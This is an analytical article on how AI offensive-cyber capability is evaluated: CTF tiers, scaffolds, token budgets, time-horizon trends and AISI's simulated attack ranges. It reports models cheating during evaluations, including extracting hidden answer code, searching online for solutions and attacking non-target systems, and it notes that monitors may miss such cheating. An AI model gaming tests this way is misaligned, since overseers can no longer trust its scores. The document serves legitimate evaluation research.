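| Easy | Solvable by practitioners with limited experience | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
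| Medium | Requires several steps, such as combining flaws | 4 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Challenging even for experienced practitioners | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The revised counts are probably correct. The first version also lists the challenges the model solved, apart from the strawman ones: four easy, four medium and one hard. The model was weak by either count, and Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it couldn't carry out a complete attack.

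Suites of this kind haven't stayed difficult for long. According to Irregular, leading models went from single-digit success rates on Cybench to almost 100% in about two years. They have also nearly saturated NYU CTF Bench, and most models went from low single digits to saturating CyberGym within 18 months. Much the same has happened to Irregular's own single-task challenges, the type that DeepMind used.

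### When human and model difficulty diverge

In DeepMind's list of solved challenges, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a higher success rate on a medium challenge (66%) than on the four easy challenges it solved (40% to 50%). The medium challenge involved a publicly known flaw in a small web-server package. The model may have memorized the flaw during training.

The model's results also varied by skill. It solved 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because avoiding detection required fewer long sequences of exact commands. In these sequences, the model often made small mistakes that an experienced person could correct in seconds, such as inventing an option that a program doesn't have.

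Which tasks are hard for models can also change from one generation to the next. Evading detection was a relative strength of Gemini 2.0 Flash but a relative weakness of GPT-6 Astra. These were different models and tests, but a fixed difficulty tier based on human performance can't reflect such differences in relative strength. AISI likewise reports that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard.

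Irregular warned in 2025 that difficulty for humans and difficulty for models might differ significantly. It still grades by human difficulty, partly because difficulty for models is a less established concept. Human grades also help to estimate what someone could do with the model's help. Irregular suggests that a model that completes an expert-level step gives its user expert-level ability. This is reasonable for that step, but the same model may fail at an easier one, and a user without the expert's skills would then be stuck.

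### Checking that higher tiers are harder for models

A designer can check the order of the tiers by running several models many times on every task. Each model's average success rate should fall from one tier to the next. DeepMind's revised results follow this pattern, although they cover only one model: it solved 100% of the strawman challenges, 50% of the easy ones, 14% of the medium ones and 8% of the hard ones. But solving one more hard challenge would have reversed the order of the last two tiers, by raising the rate for hard challenges to 17%.

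Comparing two versions of a task that differ in only one respect gives clearer evidence. DeepMind's suite contains several such pairs. In one, the model had to search a large file system for a flag without alerting software that monitored running programs. It succeeded 50% of the time when it could see how the detection worked and 5% when it couldn't. In another, the model had to encrypt the files, and hiding the detection method lowered its success rate from 44% to 10%. DeepMind rated the version with hidden detection one tier higher in both pairs, and the results support that.

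A third pair used Wazuh, a security monitoring program. The model succeeded 10% of the time in both versions, although one was graded medium and the other hard. The 50 challenges received 1,270 attempts, or about 25 each on average, so 10% means only two or three successes per version, which is too few to tell whether the versions differ in difficulty.

Limits on the attempt can make a tier look harder than it is. DeepMind allowed the model 30 turns per challenge, with one command per turn, so a challenge that needed more than 30 commands would have been impossible however skilled the model was. Designers should therefore repeat some failed attempts with a larger limit.

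When a model's results don't match a task's place in the difficulty order, the designer has to find out why before moving the task. The logs may show that the model took a shortcut, had memorised the flaw or is good at that kind of task. Tiers re-sorted by one model's results will automatically fit that model but may not fit the next, so the designer should test the new order on models whose results weren't used to sort the tasks.

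These checks work only while models still fail at some tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so its success rates can't show whether a 12-hour task is harder for it than an eight-hour one.

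## How are scores recorded so that a trend can be read from them?

A trend compares scores that evaluators collected months or years apart. If they improved the scaffold or raised the token budget in between, a higher score may reflect the new test conditions instead of a better model. Evaluators can check for this only if they wrote down the conditions each time. A full record of one result covers these items:

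| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | The name, the exact checkpoint (saved version) and the test date |
| Safeguards | Whether the developer's filters were on or off |
| Scaffold and tools | The program around the model, its instructions, and the software the model could use |
| Budget | The limits on tokens, turns and time |
| Runs | The number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or counts any success |
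| Task set | The version, the number of tasks, and any tasks the testers removed |
| Partial credit | Whether only the flag counts, or also the steps towards it |
| Cheating | How the testers looked for it and how they scored it |
| Broken runs | Whether the testers repeated, dropped or failed runs in which their own equipment broke |

The joint report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI (2024), now called CAISI, and its British counterpart already had separate sections on the agent's design, the number of attempts, their cost, and the review of transcripts. But not every evaluator reports the limits it sets.

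### The model and its safeguards

One product name can cover several versions of a model. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The first completed a simulated company network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Luck may explain part of the gain, since ten attempts is a small sample. But if both sets of results were recorded only as "Mythos Preview", they would conflict, and a reader could not tell which checkpoint produced which.

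Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests. As a trusted tester, AISI can switch these filters off, and it also gives some models access to the open internet. AISI's scores reflect what a model can do without filters, which may be much more than a member of the public could get from it. If testers left the filters on for one model in a series, that model's blocked attempts would look like a lack of skill.

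### Scaffold and tools

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025), from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI hacking, describes two cases in which a better scaffold greatly raised a score. In 2024, Meta reported that models succeeded on 5% of its buffer-overflow tests, in which the attacker writes more data into a program's memory than the program has room for. Google's security team Project Zero changed the scaffold and reached 100%. On a harder set of memory tests, the success rate rose from 24% to 76%.

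The second case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school hacking tasks, where the reported score rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. The model, the task set and the number of attempts all changed along with the scaffold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), the source of the higher score, reports that the 40% came from GPT-4, which solved 40 of the 100 tasks. The 92% came from a later model, GPT-4o, which solved 79 of 85 tasks with up to five attempts at each.

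In a fairer comparison from the same paper, GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks with a basic scaffold and ten attempts per task, and 79 with the better scaffold and five attempts per task. The better scaffold therefore nearly doubled the score of an unchanged model, even with half the attempts.

Turtayev and colleagues made simple improvements. They let the model take 30 turns instead of 10, installed missing software that it had tried to use, showed it the full history of its own actions, and had it write a plan. They then undid the changes one at a time, starting from their best version, which solved 81 tasks. Going back to 10 turns reduced the number of tasks solved by four, and removing the extra software reduced it by three. The largest drop, eight tasks, came from returning to the original way of reading the model's commands.

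Memorized answers may have raised these scores. An agent built on an older model sometimes submitted the flag of a different task, which suggests that some of the answers were in its training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks were probably easy enough to solve in a turn or two.

Evaluators may not know how far their own scaffold falls short. In March 2025, Palisade and the training company Hack The Box held a contest with 20 challenges, chosen so that Palisade's agent would solve about half. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The team behind one of those four had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while another team had spent only 17.

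A scaffold that works well on one set of tasks can also do poorly on another. One of Palisade's agents was among the four that solved 19 challenges. A week later, in a larger contest, it solved only 5 of 62, while the best AI agent solved 20. About two-thirds of those 62 challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do.

AISI spent two weeks improving its scaffold, using a separate set of development tasks to avoid tuning the scaffold to the test. The new version raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a non-optimised scaffold used.

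Keeping an old scaffold makes scores comparable over time but understates what newer models can do. Switching to a better one makes scores jump, which looks like progress in the models. A sensible compromise is to run at least one model with both scaffolds and publish the difference.

### Budgets and repeated runs

The token budget has a similar effect. In AISI's tests with Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes about twice as many tokens as the last. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense comes mainly from repeating many tasks many times.

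To find out whether a budget was large enough, evaluators can check whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this for ten models on 71 of AISI's security tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. They measured the rate of improvement at the limit as:

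rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a model that scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million improves at a rate of 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treated a rate below 1 point as a plateau. None of the ten models had plateaued, so even their scores at 50 million tokens are lower bounds.

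If evaluators record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded, they can work out the score at any lower token limit without running the test again. A run that succeeded after 8 million tokens counts as a success at a limit of 10 million and a failure at 5 million.

Repeated runs matter because the same model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 InterCode tasks when given one attempt at each, and 53 when given ten. Evaluators summarise repeated runs using the average success rate or pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

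A model's average success rate can be much lower than its pass@10, the share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its average is 20%, but its expected pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. AISI's first results, in May 2024, counted a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded, so they do not belong on the same trend line as its later averages.

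An average score also doesn't show how consistently a model solves each task. A model that always solves half the tasks and a model that solves every task half the time both score 50%. McFadyen and colleagues therefore measure reach, the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five runs, separately from reliability, how often it solves those tasks. On the security tasks, newer models improved on both measures and needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

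### Changes to the task set and partial credit

Evaluators sometimes remove tasks, which changes the percentages even if the models perform as before. Palisade excluded 15 of the 100 InterCode tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. A model that solves 40 tasks scores 40% on the original set but 47% on the reduced one. Evaluators should remove impossible tasks, but they should then recalculate older scores on the tasks that remain.

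Partial credit can also change the apparent trend. The Last Ones has 32 steps, of which the first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 never completed all 32, so it would score zero if AISI counted only complete attacks.

### Cheating and broken runs

METR, a non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

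| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and this difference comes entirely from a scoring rule. If horizons double every four months, an increase that large would take about a year and a half.

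All three rules have drawbacks. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underrate it. Counting it as a success gives credit for a skill that the model may lack. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

Security tests have the same problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the share of runs with cheating attempts in AISI's tests ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Many of these attempts may have failed. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. An automated monitor flagged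 the attempts and may have missed some.

AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in the scores it has reported. This check is useful but can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Asking the models about their own cheating is not a good substitute, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Testers also need a rule for runs that fail because of their own equipment. Tests of AI agents depend on many programs, and a bug in any of them can stop a capable model. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of an accidental misconfiguration, so a score of zero on it would reflect the testers' mistake. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single response from the model hit a 90-minute time limit. If 60 of 100 runs succeed and 10 crash, the score is 60% when the testers count the crashes as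 failures and 67% when they drop them.

### Scores by difficulty tier

In its longest-running trend, AISI tracks each difficulty tier separately. The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

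Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives later expert-level results from AISI: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The suite then had 95 tasks across all four tiers.

Estimating a rough margin of error for these scores requires guessing how many attempts each model made. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105 (75, 72, 55 and 51), which would fit five attempts at each of 21 expert tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts per task in its earlier expert-level results. If this guess is right, GPT-5.5 had three more successful attempts than Mythos Preview.

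The 95% margin around GPT-5.5's score would be about 9 percentage points if all 105 attempts were independent, but attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If the model either always or never solved each task, the 21 tasks would give only 21 independent results, and the margin would be about 19 points. GPT-5.5's interval is therefore somewhere between 63–80% and 52–91%, and its lead over Mythos Preview could easily be chance. The gap of at least 16 points between these two models and the other two is less likely to be chance, partly because all four presumably faced the same tasks.

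The record also needs this much detail to help readers interpret differences between scores, such as Mythos Preview's 73% and 68.6%. AISI might have used a different checkpoint or a revised task set for the second score, or the difference might be due to chance.

Test conditions also differ between tiers. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower tiers and 50 million on the two upper tiers. Readers can follow one tier over time, but a model's apprentice and expert scores were measured under different conditions. Starting with GPT-5, AISI also reduced the runs per task on the lower tiers from ten to five, which makes the newer scores noisier but not biased.

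### From success rates to a time horizon

Tier scores can't rise above 100%, and four tiers produce four separate trends. A time horizon combines all the tasks into one number with no upper limit. AISI used METR's method for the trend it published in 2025. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to a model's success rate against the logarithm of the time people need for each task. One way to write it is:

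p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here t is the human time for a task and p(t) is the model's predicted chance of solving it. Fitting sets h and β so that the curve matches the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast the predicted chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

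The calculation is easier to follow with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each time the task length doubles, the odds shrink by a factor of e^β. With a slope of 0.7, that factor is about 2, so doubling the length halves the odds. For a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the curve gives:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
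| 15 minutes | About 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | About 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | About 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | About 1 to 4 | 20% |

The 80% horizon is therefore about 15 minutes. The general formula is:

80% horizon = 50% horizon ÷ 2^(ln 4 / β)

If a model's 50% horizon is 60 minutes and its slope β is 0.7, its 80% horizon is shorter by ln 4 / β = 1.386 / 0.7 = 1.98 doublings, which gives 60 / 2^1.98 = 15.2 minutes. With a slope of 0.35, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of about four minutes. Two models can therefore match on one of these horizons and differ widely on the other, so a horizon means little unless its success rate is given.

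AISI's recent estimates use the 80% horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI applies this figure only to tasks similar to those in its suite.

#### What the curve leaves out

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, proposed in 2025 that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, like radioactive decay. After further analyses, he concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that success rates across different tasks can't settle whether it falls, because they mix changes during a task with differences between tasks.

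A 50% success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that a model solves each task half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never the rest. Retrying would help an attacker in the first case but not in the second. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two, which is another reason to record every run separately.

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's security tasks may behave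 differently, but a trend in time horizons measured on them could speed up or slow down for the same reason.

### AISI's doubling times

Once each model has a time horizon, AISI plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50% and the 80% horizon. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is for the 80% horizon.

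Two other groups have made comparable estimates. AISI calculates from METR's results that 80% horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to offensive security tasks with help from ten professional experts. The firm found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

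| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

AISI's two estimates cover different periods. The newer trend starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem step by step before they answer). The trend AISI published in December 2025 started in early 2023, so it included slower years. The change in the estimate therefore doesn't mean that progress suddenly sped up between November and February. Lyptus's two figures also have different starting dates, and the later start gives the faster trend.

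AISI tested how much its newer estimate depends on any single model by leaving the models out one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. That narrow range is reassuring for a trend with so few points, but the test covers only one source of error.

Errors in the human times can also distort the trend. If AISI's experts had overestimated every task by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. If they had overestimated only the long tasks, for which AISI has the fewest measured times, the newest models' horizons would be too long and progress would look faster than it was.

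AISI estimates the uncertainty in each model's horizon by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of tasks and runs from its results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the horizon. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of these estimates form the error band. The method shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, but it can't add tasks longer than any the suite contains.

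### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. In May 2026, AISI couldn't say whether these results marked a faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because the two models had nearly saturated its suite. A model's horizon can't be estimated precisely unless the suite includes tasks at which the model often fails. These two models solved nearly all of the six tasks of eight hours or more, so their results set a minimum for the horizon but barely limit how high it could be, and their error bands extend far upwards.

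AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task because, as it reported in May, models with no limit succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their horizons. With the limit and a simple scaffold, models fail often enough for AISI to calculate horizons, and the test conditions stay the same from one model to the next. AISI acknowledges that the resulting horizons understate what the models can do.

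A fixed token limit also cuts off the longest tasks first and holds back the strongest models most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person takes to do the task, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person 60 times as long therefore needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI also says that one-minute tasks need thousands of tokens and one-hour tasks need millions, which would be a much steeper rise, so these figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

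#### The revision of summer 2026

AISI measured this effect in *More compute, more capability*, published a few weeks after the May estimates. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

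AISI doesn't convert that slope into a new doubling time. If the doubling time at the lower limit were 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would have a doubling time of 2.9 months. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month figure came from a longer period and didn't include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

For these estimates, AISI used "a penalised-logistic fit to token-censored success rates". "Token-censored" presumably means that a run counts as a failure at a given token limit if it succeeded only after passing that limit. A penalised fit discourages extreme values, so it can give a finite horizon even when a model solves nearly every task. That probably explains how AISI could calculate horizons at 50 million tokens after saying in May that very high success rates made this impossible.

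The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, though, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. It depends on the shape of the curve and the strength of the penalty, so it is much less certain than the finding that a higher limit lengthens horizons.

A low, fixed limit is useful for comparing models over time, while a high one gives a closer estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve. AISI now tests models at several budgets and recommends reporting the whole curve of scores across them.

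By late October 2026, AISI had published no further post devoted to the doubling time, but it had compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the leading closed ones. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a time horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter.

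## What have simulated networks with planted attack paths shown?

In the ranges covered here, builders plant a chain of weaknesses across a simulated network, and the model has to find and use them in order. AISI began publishing detailed results from two such ranges in March 2026, when no model could finish either. By May, one model had finished the longer attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

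The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate zones), and the planted attack path has 32 steps. The model starts inside the network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it has no passwords or other credentials at the start. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from machine to machine.

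Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery. Part of the attack goes through ordinary IT systems.

AISI counts the steps a model completes and the milestones it reaches. In The Last Ones, the milestones run from M1, initial reconnaissance (working out what is on the network), to M9, control of the whole network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

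The steps vary in length. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which introduced the ranges in March, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. That is an average of about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and about 48 minutes for each of the last ten. A model that has completed two-thirds of the steps has therefore done less than half of the work, measured in expert time. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to about 20 hours.

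### More tokens, more steps

For the March paper, AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with different token budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps and never got past 3.

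As on AISI's single tasks, progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps. AISI saw no sign of a plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. For Opus 4.6, a 59% increase would mean going from 9.8 steps to 15.6, which fits the average of 16 that AISI reported for it in April. A rough formula for Opus 4.6 is therefore:

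steps ≈ 9.8 + 5.8 × log₁₀(tokens ÷ 10 million)

By this formula, each doubling of the budget adds about 1.7 steps. If the trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 67 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps. AISI says a 100-million-token run with this model costs roughly $85, so the attack would cost about $57,000. The trend probably wouldn't continue that far, because the later steps are longer and Opus 4.6 may be unable to do some of them at any budget. Two months after its release, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack with no more than 100 million tokens.

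A larger token budget requires money but no technical skill from the person running the attack. The size of the budget also determines whether a test can detect a complete attack. In July 2026, AISI reported that no model had completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a test with a limit of 10 million would have recorded no completions.

The upper ends of some curves are based on few runs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens, but only five of up to 100 million. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had no runs above 10 million, so the results don't show how much a larger budget would have helped these older models on this range.

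To find which budget gives an attacker the best value, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if a run on a range cost $85 and three in ten runs succeeded, each success would cost about $283. With a very small budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult single tasks.

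### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Its first checkpoint finished in three of ten attempts. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than an average run by Opus 4.6. Much of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three complete runs.

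On Cooling Tower, the same checkpoint got stuck in the IT part of the range, so AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial systems.

The newer checkpoint, tested by May, was the first model version to complete Cooling Tower. AISI reported at the same time that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier given AISI's figure as 2 of 10.

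The apparent improvement between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints, from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones, could be due to chance. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide the nine completions at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37 by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). That is far above the usual threshold of 5%. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 completions out of 10 to get below the threshold, since 8 would have given p ≈ 0.07.

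The completion counts on The Last Ones therefore can't show that the newer checkpoint was better. The Cooling Tower result also favors the newer checkpoint, but it is weak evidence too. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts there, its 0 of 10 against the newer one's 3 of 10 gives p ≈ 0.21. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

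Later models went further on The Last Ones. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and both came close to completing the full attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

### How reliable does each step have to be?

A complete attack requires all 32 steps. Suppose that a model has the same chance p of completing each step, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ends the run. Its chance of finishing is then p³². The two completion rates for Mythos Preview imply these values of p:

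- 30% completion: p = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%
- 60% completion: p = 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

On a long attack path, a small improvement at each step makes a large difference to how often a model finishes. A model that completed each step 90% of the time would finish only about 3% of its runs. This may partly explain why completions went from zero to fairly common within months.

Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult. A password found early may help with several later steps, and a mistake about the network's layout may cause several to fail. The model can also retry a failed step, but this uses tokens it may need later. The 96.3% is therefore only an average across the attack path. A model that always completed 31 of the steps and had a 30% chance on the remaining one would also finish 30% of its runs. Doubling its chance on that step would double its completion rate.

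The step counts for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint suggest that some steps were harder than others. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success, the average run would complete about 18 steps and the average failed run about 12. The actual averages were 22 steps for all runs and about 18 for failed runs. Failures came later than a constant success rate predicts, which fits AISI's estimate that the later steps take an expert longer. But seven failed runs are too few to rule out luck.

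### Why models stall

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares open-weight and closed models on The Last Ones. Each open model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models even at its release. AISI considers this weaker evidence than its results on single tasks because it has few ranges.

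On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI points out that the curves can't show why a model stalls. It may lack the security skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going.

The reason a model stalls affects how much a cheap model could help an attacker. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. Repeated runs would help if the model usually failed through bad luck or a poor early choice, but not if it could never do the step where it stalled.

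### AgentCyberRange

In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) investigated stalls by giving models hints and seeing which ones helped. They used a set of ranges built at Fudan University in China. Unlike AISI, they published their test environments, so other researchers can repeat the experiments, although future models may train on the tasks.

AgentCyberRange has two parts. The web part contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 74 are real flaws, 18 of which had no public description. The researchers planted the other 36 in places that take some exploring to reach. In WordPress, for example, they removed a safety check from a function in the administration area, so the model has to get into that area before it can find the flaw.

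The other part contains eight company-like networks with 156 internal machines, of which 43 are on a planted attack path and 113 are decoys. The model starts with only the address of an entry point and has to break into the entry machine, a stage that AISI's ranges leave out. The grading program scores a run by checking markers on each machine. Some markers are in a folder reserved for administrators, so the program can distinguish full control of a machine from ordinary user access.

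Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a scaffold, with three attempts at each task. These are the results without hints:

| Model and scaffold | Web vulnerabilities found, average | Network targets taken, average | Network targets taken in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
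| Qwen-3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6, Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The network percentages appear to be based on 41 targets, which would mean GPT-5.5 took 13 on average. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials for safety reasons, and Liu and colleagues left those trials out of its score.

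GPT-5.5 could sometimes finish AISI's 32-step attack, but it took less than a third of the targets in Liu and colleagues' networks. Different test conditions explain some of this gap. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Liu and colleagues stopped each network run after 500 actions or two hours, and GPT-5.5 used about 37 million tokens on average. The two-hour limit probably cut off some of the other models. GLM-5.1's runs, for example, lasted 111 minutes on average.

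Results also varied greatly between the eight networks. The best models took nearly every target in some and never got past the entry point in others. This is a reason to be careful with AISI's results, because a model's success on The Last Ones may depend partly on how well that attack path suits it.

Attempts at the same network also differed. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable messaging service with a ready-made tool but failed. In another, it wrote its own attack program and took over the machine.

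#### Which hints helped

In the web part, telling a model which pages were vulnerable raised its success rate by as much as 21.8 percentage points. Adding the type of vulnerability helped less. The models therefore struggled mainly to find the right place to attack. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the start page, but only 11% of those six away.

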